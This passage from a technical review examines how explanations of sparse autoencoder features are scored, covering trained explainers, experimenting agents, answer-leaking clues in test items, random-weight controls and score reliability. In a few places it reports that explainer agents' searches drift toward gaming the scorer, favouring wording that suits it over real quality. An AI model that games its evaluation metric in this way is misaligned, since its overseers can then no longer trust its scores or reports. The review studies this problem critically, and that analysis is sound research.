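*SAEExplainer* applies a similar idea to SAE latents. The researchers add the feature's direction to the explainer's internal activations at a placeholder token, without giving it any activating text. The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. It then writes several candidates for each new feature, and the researchers use the reward described earlier to select the one whose wording leads to the most activating text. They train the explainer to prefer this candidate to a plausible one that did worse.

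On an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of this training raised the input test score by 20 points and the output test score by 5. A second round, using candidates from the improved model, raised both again. For one feature, the explanation changed from "HTML tags and their attributes" to the opening tag for a table footnote, and finally to superscript tags. Only text generated from the last explanation activated the feature.

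The trained explainer also did well against Neuronpedia explanations by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was best at producing activating text in all six combinations of model and layer, and best on the input test in five. Both tests resemble its reward, since they use text that a model writes from the explanation. But it also led on the output test in five of the six combinations, and its reward did not cover that test. This may be because a feature's direction carries information about its effect on the output, and this explainer takes the direction itself as input.

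A trained explainer doesn't always outperform the model it learned from. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a model to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. In a side experiment, this model was also trained on about 45,000 explanations of SAE features, all with detection scores above 80%. It became significantly better at describing features but did not surpass the GPT-5 mini baseline. The selection of training data may explain this result. The filter removed whole features whose explanations scored badly, whereas Choi and colleagues picked the best of 50 explanations of the same neuron. Removing features favours those that are easy to explain, and doesn't show the model how a good explanation differs from an ordinary one, as Choi and colleagues' method does.

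### Agents that run experiments

Sampling produces many guesses from much the same evidence, but an agent can also gather new evidence by writing text to test an idea and measuring whether the feature fires. The table compares six agents, including InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. To help interpret the gains, it also shows whether each agent sees the score, which would let it adjust its wording to suit the scorer, and whether the features were chosen for being hard, which would leave more room for improvement.

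| Agent | Compared with | Feedback to the agent | Features chosen as hard? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-shot AutoInterp* | Current automated methods | Activations | Yes | 7.7% greater prediction accuracy |
| *SAGE* | Neuronpedia's one-pass method | Activations | No, random | Predictive accuracy 0.71 against 0.64 |
| *NeuronScope* | Itself without refinement | The score | ? | Correlation higher by 0.05 to 0.10 |
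| InterpAgent | One-pass explanations by the same model | The scores | ? | A refined explanation ranked first for 64–83% of features |
| *From Input to Output* | Its own first drafts | The scores | No | Input score 91.4% against 82.1% |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Delphi | The scores | ? | Roughly a tie |

*SAGE* has the cleanest comparison with a one-pass method, because GPT-5 wrote the explanations for both methods. It used ten random features from each of four layers in three models. For each feature, the agent starts with four rival explanations and writes a text to test each one. It then accepts, rejects or revises each explanation according to how strongly the feature fires on the text.

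The paper reports two scores. The first measures whether text written from the explanation activates the feature, and its average over the 12 layers rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The second measures how well the explanation predicts activations on held-out data. It rose from 0.64 to 0.71, with an improvement in 11 layers and a tie in the other. The larger gain on the first score is unsurprising because the agent runs a very similar test while it works. The gain on the second score, which is closer to detection, is modest.

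An agent can improve an explanation with little effect on its predictive score. For example, Neuronpedia had explained one feature as negative contractions using "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation from either, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". As in the "stop" example, a test on random passages would hardly penalise the broad explanation. The method in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* addresses this by collecting non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. *From Input to Output* uses the same idea for its near misses.

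*Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports a gain similar in size to *SAGE*'s gain in predictive accuracy, but only for features that were difficult to interpret. If researchers pick a feature because its first explanation scored badly, a second explanation will tend to score higher through regression to the mean, even if it is no better. A fair baseline therefore needs new one-pass explanations of the same features. The individual cases may be stronger evidence. The agents explained some features that had looked opaque to the researchers, including one that fires on tokens expressing conceptual parallelism.

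In *NeuronScope*, the agent sees all its earlier explanations and their scores. Refinement raised the correlation by about 0.05 on Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.06 to 0.10 on Gemma-2-2B and by 0.10 on Qwen3-4B. In a check on 20 Llama neurons, scores had almost stopped rising after five rounds. The paper concludes that five rounds are enough, which is reasonable advice for running this agent. But the plateau isn't evidence that the neurons have no better explanations, for the same reason that the score at which an explainer levels off isn't the highest score possible.

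InterpAgent's win rates are close to or below what chance would produce. A refined explanation ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. The ranking compared each original explanation with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time. By that standard, refinement made little difference with Claude or Gemini. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first 37% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance.

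The ranking averages seven metrics. One of them, a version of fuzzing, marks random tokens in activating passages and gives credit whenever the scorer accepts them, which favours explanations broad enough to fit almost any token. Still, some of the refinements were clear improvements. For a feature that fires on informal French, the original explanation described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, whereas all four refined versions mentioned French.

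*From Input to Output* has the best evidence that scores can keep rising with more effort. It tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 25 features. With a restricted budget, Claude Code used 3.1 million tokens per feature and reached an input score of 84.0%. Without a limit, it used 13.3 million and reached 94.0%. The sample is small, but there is no sign of a plateau at the lower budget.

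The paper's own agent also improved with experience, by storing lessons from features it had already explained. After 120 features, it passed all its tests on 92% of new features, up from 58%, and needed fewer rounds. Most of that gain came within the first 20 features. The lessons also helped on a different model, where the input score was 80.5% with them and 75.3% without. Since the agent learns from revisions that satisfied its tests, some lessons may be more about the tests than the features.

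Comparing an agent with a single pass can't show whether any gain comes from the agent's experiments or only from its extra attempts. Best-of-$k$ sampling at the same cost would be a fairer baseline. Parkhamchuk and Payne's cheapest agent runs cost $0.39, which would pay for about 60 one-pass explanations, each with its own detection test, at the prices Paulo and colleagues reported for their pipeline. The two studies used different scorer models with different prices, so the real number could be much lower, but it would probably still be large enough for sampling to help.

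### When more information or more steps did not help

In 2024, EleutherAI tried giving its explainer instructions to reason step by step, the strength of each activation, and a list of the tokens the feature promotes. None of these significantly raised scores on SAEs for GPT-2 or Llama 3 8B. The explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations. Choi and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning lowered scores, and suspected it made the samples less varied.

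These results come from models that are more than two years old. EleutherAI suspected that the cause was the explainer's size or the compression applied to reduce the cost of running it. Giving the explainer examples from the whole activation range, as in the test, did help.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tied with Delphi, and this result is harder to dismiss as a product of old models. But in several runs the agent found a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it and ended with a worse one. The agent in *From Input to Output* avoids this by returning to its best earlier round. An agent that submits its last draft loses the main advantage of best-of-$k$ sampling, even if its experiments are good.

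The tie could also hide gains on a minority of features. Suppose a quarter of features are hard, and an agent gains 7.7 points on those and nothing on the others. The average gain is then 1.9 points. If the difference between two explainers has a standard deviation of 10 points across features, detecting that gain would take more than 200 features by the sample-size formula given earlier, whereas Parkhamchuk and Payne had 27.

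### Choosing explanations by their scores

Any search that keeps the highest-scoring explanation selects for everything that raises the score, including things that have nothing to do with quality. A simple model makes this precise. Let the score of a candidate be

$$S=Q+W+\varepsilon ,$$

where $Q$ is the part due to the quality of the explanation, $W$ the part due to how well its wording suits the scorer, and $\varepsilon$ luck with the test passages. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed among the candidates, the expected share of the gain that comes from quality is

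$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_W^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that part from one candidate to the next.

Suppose quality, wording and luck contribute to an explanation's score with standard deviations of 2, 2 and 1 points. If picking the best candidate raises the score by 5 points, about 2.2 of them come from quality, 2.2 from wording and 0.6 from luck. Scoring the winner on fresh passages removes the gain from luck, which leaves 4.4 points, half of them still from wording. A different scorer would remove some of the gain from wording, provided that wording didn't affect its scores in the same way.

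The formula also shows why some searches are more worthwhile than others. The five explanations of the "ab" neuron stated different hypotheses, so their quality varied a lot and the highest score probably identified the best one. On feature 7, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tried 45 rephrasings of a single theory for a 2% gain. Such rephrasings hardly differ in quality, so almost any gain has to come from wording or luck. If scores vary with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, which is fewer than two passages on a 200-passage test, the best of 45 equally good versions will beat their average by 2 points.

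Parkhamchuk and Payne's script, which kept the highest-scoring result of several strategies, outscored both Delphi and the agent. This is evidence that Delphi and the agent had not reached the score ceiling on every feature, but only if the script's lead holds on fresh passages, because a lucky score can exceed the ceiling on average performance. They report no such check in their post.

Even a lead that survived would not mean the script's explanations were better, because the script used only scores, and wording alone can change a score a great deal. The expert's explanation of feature 1 covered everything Delphi's did but scored 38.5 points lower. A script that happened to choose the more usable of two such explanations would gain many points without any new information about the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne themselves say every approach they tried moved toward gaming the scoring method.

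The score affects what an agent investigates as well as how it writes. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent neglected its steering tool, but the agent in *From Input to Output* has to explain the feature's effect on the output, so it regularly intervenes on the feature. Its output score is the share of the promoted tokens' total increase that the explanation covers, minus a penalty for suppressed tokens the explanation wrongly includes. On 100 features, the agent averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for explanations from TokenChange, the one-pass method described earlier.

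The agent refined its explanations against this score and TokenChange did not, so the comparison favours the agent. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also wrote and judged the explanations. But when GPT-5.6 Sol rejudged the output explanations from the same evidence, it agreed with 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions, so most of the passes don't seem to depend on a model judging its own wording.

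## How much of a score can be earned without reading the explanation

A search that keeps the highest-scoring explanation can reward wording or luck. The way a pipeline builds its test items can also reveal the answers, so a scorer could do well with any explanation or none. Chen tested for this by writing simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the text, then running them on the same items as the language-model scorers. Several of the rules scored higher than the models.

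### Clues in the test items

Most of the data are fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones.

The position of the marked tokens is one clue to the right answer. Neuronpedia cuts each passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, and 91.3% of the activating passages peak on the centre token. The software marks the strongly firing tokens in activating passages, so the marks almost always include the centre. In non-activating passages, it marks positions that it picks after resetting its random seed, and these almost never include the centre. Answering "yes" whenever the centre token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models averaged 0.838 on the same items, with 0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B.

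Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scorer's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the non-activating passages were really at random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the models on only 523 of 1,001 runs.

The number of marks is a more reliable clue because it doesn't depend on the seed. The non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks scores 0.969. In newer runs for Gemma-2-2B, the passages are longer and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552. Counting marks still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the models, though this sample covers just 12 features.

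Current versions of Delphi leak the answer in a different way. In every non-activating passage of 32 tokens, the code marks position 24, counting from zero. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. Answering "yes" unless position 24 is marked is therefore right on 95.7% of activating passages and all non-activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.978. Detection shows all passages without marks, so none of these rules work on it.

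Simulation scoring also has clues that can be used without the explanation. On Neuronpedia's short passages, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732. OpenAI's 2023 test files don't centre passages this way, but they list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere scores 0.227 over 400 neurons, whereas GPT-4's published simulations score 0.160. GPT-4 didn't have access to the order of the passages, so it can't have used it. But the result shows how much a simulator can score by identifying the active passages without identifying the active tokens within them.

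Chen separates the two kinds of credit with an identity:

$$r=\underbrace{r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}}_{\text{within passages}}+\underbrace{\eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b}_{\text{between passages}} .$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations within passages, after subtracting each passage's mean, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passage means. $\eta$ measures how much of the variation in true activations lies between passages, and $\hat\eta$ is the same measure for the predictions. A simulator that predicted each passage's true mean for every token in it would score exactly $\eta$. On OpenAI's files, $\eta$ is 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

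### A limit on rules that use only the marks

A general result limits how well any rule can do from the marks alone. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of marks over activating passages and $P_-$ the distribution over non-activating ones. For any rule $g$ that uses nothing but the marks,

$$\text{balanced accuracy}(g)\le\frac12\bigl(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\bigr).$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two kinds of passage in how often any yes-or-no property of the marks holds. Examples of such properties are "the centre has a mark" and "there are exactly four marks". If a property holds for 95% of activating passages and 5% of the others, and no property differs more, the distance is 0.9 and no rule that uses only the marks can score above 0.95. If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of passage, the distance is zero and every such rule scores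 0.5.

A simple fix is to give each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating passage of the same length. A scorer could then beat chance only by using the text or the explanation. Chen derived this fix but did not build or test any items with it.

### Natural passages and shuffled explanations

To remove the position clue from simulation, Chen first joined four of the short passages into a longer one, but this only moved the clue to the centres of the four pieces, where a fixed rule still scored 0.496. The version that worked used 64-token passages of ordinary web text. For each of 49 features, five passages contained an activation at a random position and five were random text. The centre rule then scored 0.003, and the best single position, chosen after seeing the results, scored 0.015.

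The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It achieved an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given explanations shuffled between features. Telling tokens apart within passages accounted for 0.285 of the 0.331. Llama 3.1 8B's score also depended on the explanations, falling from 0.194 with the real ones to 0.019 with shuffled ones. But its 0.194 was not clearly better than the 0.171 scored by a rule that used the true activations to pick the best position for each feature.

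Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features on Neuronpedia's short passages, and its score fell for 44 of the 49 features on the new passages. Something other than the clue may have caused some of the drop, since the new passages are longer and a larger share of them are random text.

When the same control was applied to detection on 50 GPT-2 features, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.803 with the real explanations and 0.504, close to chance, with shuffled ones. Chen reports no such control for fuzzing, but Paulo and colleagues had found a median score of 0.51 for random explanations on both detection and fuzzing with their own scorer.

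### Whether the clues change any conclusions

A clue does harm only if scorers use it or if it changes which features or explanations look best. The evidence for either is weak. To see whether scorers followed the centre clue, Chen looked for stored fuzzing items on which the clue pointed to the wrong answer, and found only 16 for each of three scorers. Each scorer answered at least 14 of the 16 correctly. Eleven were activating passages with no mark at the centre, and the scorers correctly answered "yes" on 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were non-activating passages with a mark at the centre, and every scorer rejected all five.

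It is less clear whether scorers use the number of marks. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting rule also did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. This could mean that they use the count, or only that features with sharp activations are easier to score by any method.

The ranking test compared Jev's scores for 49 features on the two sets of passages. The rank correlation was 0.73, higher than the 0.51 between Jev's scores on the short passages and the scores of the centre rule. This result did not meet the criterion Chen had fixed in advance for showing that the position clue reorders features. But the test could only have detected a severe problem, since in simulated rankings it detected harm only when the clue made up at least about 60% of the score.

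A further test compared explanations of the same feature, which makes it closer to the 2026 comparison of explainers. Neuronpedia had 105 explanations for the 49 features, usually two for each. Jev picked the same winner on both sets of passages for 36 features, compared with about 24 expected by chance. The other 13 are weak evidence that the clue changed the winner, because two halves of the same set also disagreed on the best explanation for 25% to 31% of features, about as often as a half of one set disagreed with a half of the other.

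Random choices would disagree for about 52% of features. The disagreement rate was 25% to 31%, so if Jev reliably told the explanations apart for some features and chose at random for the rest, it chose at random for roughly half of all features or slightly more. Choices based on the full sets should be more reliable, because those sets have twice as many passages as the halves, but this test was too small to show whether clues affect the choice of explanation.

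Clues in the passages are a more serious problem for scorers trained on them. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens fire, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations reached 0.438, which is 83% as high. On natural passages, the model trained with explanations reached only 0.193. A prompted language model isn't trained on these passages, which may be why it doesn't use clues that a trained scorer would.

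The way a test is built can also favour one explainer. When Chen built items with Delphi's code, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 activating test passages for each feature. If Parkhamchuk and Payne's test had the same overlap, it may have helped Delphi. If seeing those passages raised recall on them by 20 points, balanced accuracy would rise by $\frac12\times0.2\times0.2=0.02$, or 2 points, which is nearly all of Delphi's average lead over the agent.

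### Scores on networks with random weights

Another kind of control keeps the explanations and changes the network. Heap and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In one version of the copies, they used each model's weights from before training began. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. One of these two also replaced the table that gives each token its initial vector, and the other kept it. Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE.

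In a control experiment, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so even the same word had a different input each time it appeared. The explanations should be useless in this control.

Fuzzing and detection scores were similar for the trained and random networks and near chance for the control. The paper shows the averages only in charts, but it also gives fuzzing scores for 16 randomly chosen features from each version of the largest model. Averaging those gives the following figures, with a standard error of about 0.03 on each average score for the trained and random networks. Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, and is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token.

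| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Mean fuzzing AUROC | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Random weights, original token vectors | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random weights and token vectors | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The entropy column supports the earlier suggestion that random networks have simple features, most of which fire on a single token, such as "vegetables". In the trained networks, features spread over more tokens in later layers, and some of them still score well. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned, because the score may reflect simple patterns in text that remain even when the weights are random. They do not conclude that SAEs trained on real models find nothing more.

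So most of the scores may be accurate and the features merely dull. But some of the listed explanations look wrong and still score well. One feature of a random network fires on the letters "cou", as in "couple", in all five of its sample passages, but its explanation is about polite expressions of gratitude and scores 0.946. Another fires on "unted", as in "haunted" and "headhunted", but its explanation is about the token "ol" and scores 0.926. These features may also fire on text that the samples leave out, or the scorer may not have needed the explanations. Shuffling the explanations among features would help show which.

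The noise control is some evidence that the scorer usually needed the explanation. The control's features went through the same scoring pipeline, so if Llama could get fuzzing items right from the marks alone, it might have scored above chance on those features too.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, each latent's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. Explanations of these latents averaged 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for explanations of a normally trained SAE's latents. Korznikov and colleagues argue that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

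That may be right, but the comparison is weaker evidence about detection than it seems. It restricted the directions the SAE uses to rebuild activations. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, could still learn freely, and detection tests only when a latent fires. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so detection scores did respond to a change in the encoder.

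Testing single features by their effect on the output may better separate real features from random ones. Paulo and colleagues used an SAE with random directions as a baseline for their intervention score and found that its features had uninterpretable effects on the output, even in late layers.

### The usable range of a score

Both kinds of control can help interpret a plateau. Let $F$ be the score of the best explanation-free rule on a test and $C$ the score ceiling, which no explanation can exceed. By Chen's standard, a score at or below $F$ is no evidence for an explanation, so the usable range lies between $F$ and $C$ and has width $C-F$.

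The range shrinks as clues settle more of the items. If a rule gets a share $q$ of them right from clues and guesses on the rest, it scores

$$F=q+\frac{1-q}{2}=\frac{1+q}{2}.$$

When the ceiling $C$ is 1 and clues settle a fraction $q$ of the items, the score range has width $(1-q)/2$. The width is 0.5 when there are no clues and 0.1 when clues settle 80% of the items. An unreliable scorer also narrows the range, by lowering $C$.

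Now suppose an explanation is a fraction $u$ of the way from useless to the best possible, so that a scorer that also uses the clues gives it

$$S=F+u\,(C-F).$$

The table gives invented scores for three explanations on two tests with the same ceiling of 0.90.

| Explanation | $u$ | Score when $F=0.50$ | Score when $F=0.86$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.880 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.820 | 0.892 |
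| Third | 0.95 | 0.880 | 0.898 |

The third explanation closes three quarters of the gap between the second explanation and the best possible one. This raises the score by 6 points on the first test but by only 0.6 points on the second, which most people would call a plateau. For a single feature tested on 200 passages, the whole usable range of the second test is less than two standard errors, so an agent searching for higher scores on such a test would mostly select explanations that scored well by chance.

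A plateau on a test with a wide range is better evidence that the explainers are about equally good, at least at what the test measures. The table compares the best explanation-free rule with actual scorers on the tests described above. The first two rows and the last give balanced accuracy, and the other two give correlations.

| Test | Best explanation-free rule | Scorer, real explanation | Scorer, shuffled explanation |
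|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.838 | – |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B | 0.981 | 0.794 | – |
| Simulation, OpenAI's files | 0.227 | 0.197 (Jev) | 0.017 |
| Simulation, natural passages | 0.015 | 0.331 (Jev) | 0.013 |
| Detection, GPT-2 small | 0.5 (no marks) | 0.803 (Jev) | 0.504 |

On the two fuzzing tests, the best rule scores within 0.02 of perfect, and the models' average is far below that. Strictly, those averages are therefore no evidence about the explanations, but that seems too harsh for scorers that don't use the clues. If a scorer falls to chance when it gets the wrong explanation, its scores can range from chance to perfect, however well a rule could do. In Chen's test on OpenAI's files, for example, Jev scored below the best rule but lost nearly all of its score when the explanations were shuffled.

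The shuffled score is therefore the more relevant lower limit when comparing explainers with one fixed scorer. The best rule matters more when someone trains a scorer on such items, or when a high score is the only evidence that the scorer used the explanation. Either limit can differ between pipelines, which is another reason not to compare raw scores across them, besides the instability that van der Ben and colleagues found.

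Chen's rules use only how the items are constructed, so a rule that also used the text might score higher. For example, Delphi's detection test shows the scorer five passages at once, and activating passages often share a word. A scorer could guess that passages resembling each other are the activating ones. Random explanations score at chance, which suggests that models don't do this much, but doesn't show that it's impossible.

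In Parkhamchuk and Payne's tests, Delphi outscored the experts by about 27 points on detection and 20 on fuzzing, so the range on each test was at least that wide, unless the experts' explanations did worse than shuffled ones would have. A narrow range therefore can't explain why the agent and Delphi scored so close together on those two tests. On embedding, the gap between Delphi and the experts was only 1.6 points, so the range may have been narrow, although random explanations scored near chance on that test in Paulo and colleagues' work.

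A test with a wide range may still fail to respond to some kinds of improvement. On the synthetic features of Zhang and Wang, for example, yes-or-no tests rarely favoured the correct explanation over a version with the strong and moderate cases swapped. Such a test could separate either explanation from a shuffled one and still be saturated for the difference between the correct and swapped versions.

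Shuffling the 27 existing sets of explanations and running Haiku again would measure the lower limit directly and would cost about as much as the original scoring. The rule that counts marks needs no model and could run on the stored fuzzing items in seconds.

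## Whether the scores are steady enough to show a difference

A test can have plenty of room between useless and perfect explanations and still fail to rank explainers, if its scores come out differently on every run. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the scores change. Using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, they varied four parts of the pipeline:

- the corpus that supplied the passages: the Pile (the SAEs' own training data), general web text from C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
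- the draw of activating passages, with five random samples of ten from each feature's top 100
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

They also compared three SAE architectures. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, on simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity measure.

### Agreement from one run to the next

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how well repeated scores of the same features agree. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ be the variance of the features' stable scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ the variance of one feature's score from run to run. Then

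$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

A reliability of 1 means that every feature gets the same score on each run. When reliability is near 0, the differences between features on any one run are almost all noise. Van der Ben and colleagues call 0.75 or more good and anything below 0.5 poor. The table gives their values for Pythia, then Apertus.

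| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Detection scores hardly depend on how an explanation is worded but depend heavily on which passages the pipeline draws. The small size of the test could explain this, since each score rests on only ten activating and ten non-activating passages. With an average score of about 0.6 and independent verdicts on each passage, chance would give a feature's score a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07 even in the least noisy case, where every error is a missed activating passage. The scores of different features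 on a single draw had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06, so chance could account for nearly all of the spread.

The negative ICCs for simulation make the scores look less consistent than they are. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that the one-way ICC, which van der Ben and colleagues used for draws, is misleading when some runs score higher than others across the board, as happened here. On Pythia, the mean simulation score was −0.124 on one draw and 0.522 on another, far too large a gap to be chance in an average over 239 features, and the five draws ranked in the same order on Apertus. Something about each draw seems to have shifted all the features together. With those shifts removed, the published means and standard deviations imply ICCs that are higher but still poor, about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, assuming that every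 feature had a score on all five draws.

Scores for a single feature could also vary widely between draws. For one Pythia feature, the five draws led to almost identical explanations about algebraic equations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The scores therefore need checking even when the explanations agree. The published simulation prompt calls for one number per passage instead of one per token, so each correlation may rest on very few points, which would help explain the variation.

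Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone, because even a paraphrase changes its scores. This may apply only to their version of fuzzing, which gave mean scores between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance. When almost every feature scores near chance, there are few real differences to reproduce. By contrast, Delphi and the agent averaged 79% and 77% on fuzzing in the 2026 experiment.

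### Pipeline against architecture

The study also measured how much each source contributed to the variation in scores. Architecture accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus, and for 3% or less in the other seven combinations of model and metric. Corpus was the largest source for detection, at 60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus. The draw was the largest for simulation, at 50% on Pythia and 47% on Apertus. The headline finding is that pipeline choices together outweigh architecture. This compares four sources with one, but corpus alone outweighed architecture in every combination.

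This is a good reason not to compare scores from papers with different pipelines. But architectures can still score differently under the same pipeline. Two of them differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation for Pythia, and 100 features from each would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size. The same two hardly differed on fuzzing or purity.

Low agreement between corpora may reflect real specialisation. If a feature responds to something common on the web and rare in code, its score ought to change between the two. For one Pythia feature, the explanation was about infectious disease on three corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub code, and both descriptions may be right. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this point but answer that agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. Their evidence for that pair is somewhat unclear. They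 cite an overlap of top-scoring features of 0.68 times chance on both models, but that figure matches their table's average over all pairs of corpora for simulation on Pythia, and the table gives 0.97 for Apertus. Specialisation can't explain differences between draws, because those come from a single corpus.

The study used one scorer and one layer of each model, and van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that the results hold for other scorers or layers. They also call the division of variance approximate. *C²R* provides a little evidence about changing the scorer. When it replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the correlation between the old and new scores was above 0.81 for every SAE training method it compared. Both scorers come from OpenAI, so a scorer from another developer might agree less.

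### Steady averages, unsteady features

The mean detection scores were much steadier than the ICC suggests. Over the five draws, the mean stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 on Pythia and between 0.599 and 0.604 on Apertus. Switching explainers, which van der Ben and colleagues also tried with the ten-word limit described earlier, moved the mean by only 0.006. But the ten highest-scoring Pythia features changed almost completely from one draw to another, with fewer than one feature in common on average. After a paraphrase, nine of the ten stayed the same.

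Psychologists have seen this pattern in experiments on people. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) asked why tasks with robust effects do not reliably measure differences between individuals. In the Stroop task, for example, people are slower to name the colour of blue ink when the ink spells "red". The effect shows up even in small samples, but one person's slowdown can differ considerably between sessions.

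Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains that reliability depends on the ratio of the two variances, while a test of an average depends on their sum. For an average over $n$ randomly chosen features, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{n}} .$$

If the variance is 30 squared percentage points between features and 6 within them, the ICC is 0.83. If the two variances are swapped, the ICC is 0.17. In both cases, the average over 100 features has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points.

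Noise still makes differences between averages harder to detect. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability matters for more than individual differences, because it also weakens differences between groups. If the groups are two SAEs, noise that lowers the ICC from 1 to 0.178 multiplies the number of features needed to detect a given difference by 1/0.178, or about 5.6.

Judging which explainer is better overall requires a steady average difference between their scores on the same features. Reliable single scores matter for other purposes, such as picking the best of 25 explanations or deciding whether an agent's latest revision is an improvement. They also matter for the count of wins in the 2026 experiment, because when the agent and Delphi nearly tie on a feature, either could win on another run.

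A high ICC wouldn't guarantee that a score can distinguish between explanations of the same feature, because the ICC compares features with each other. In Chen's two sets of passages, the split-half ceilings for ranking features were 0.925 and 0.888, but the best-scoring explanation of a feature often differed between halves of the same set. Two explanations of one feature presumably differ much less than two features do.

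### How many draws a single score needs

Averaging over several draws makes a score more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, from the theory of psychological testing, predicts how much. If one draw has reliability $\rho$, the average of $m$ draws has reliability

$$\rho_m=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{\rho_m(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-\rho_m)} .$$

For detection on Pythia, raising the ICC from 0.178 to 0.75 takes $3\times0.822/0.178\approx13.9$, or 14 draws. On Apertus, raising it from 0.071 to 0.75 takes $3\times0.929/0.071\approx39.3$, or 40 draws. These numbers are rough, because the 95% intervals for the two ICCs correspond to 10 to 21 draws on Pythia and 20 to 212 on Apertus.

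The formula assumes that all draws measure the same quantity, with errors that are independent and equally large. The draws in this study don't fully meet these assumptions. Forty samples of ten from a pool of 100 use each passage four times on average, so their average would precisely estimate a feature's score on its strongest 100 passages, but not on weaker ones. Each draw also produced a new explanation, so the average measures how easy a feature is to explain. To measure the quality of one explanation, a researcher would have to keep it fixed and draw only new test passages.

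By the same formula, a test with 200 passages, the probable size in the 2026 experiment and ten times the size used here, would have a reliability of 0.68 on Pythia and 0.43 on Apertus. The scores in the 2026 experiment were probably more reliable than that, because the agent's and Delphi's average scores correlated at 0.81, and the correlation between two sets of scores with independent errors and the same reliability can't exceed that reliability. If both explainers were tested on the same passages, however, some of their errors were shared, which would also raise the correlation.

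### What 27 features can show

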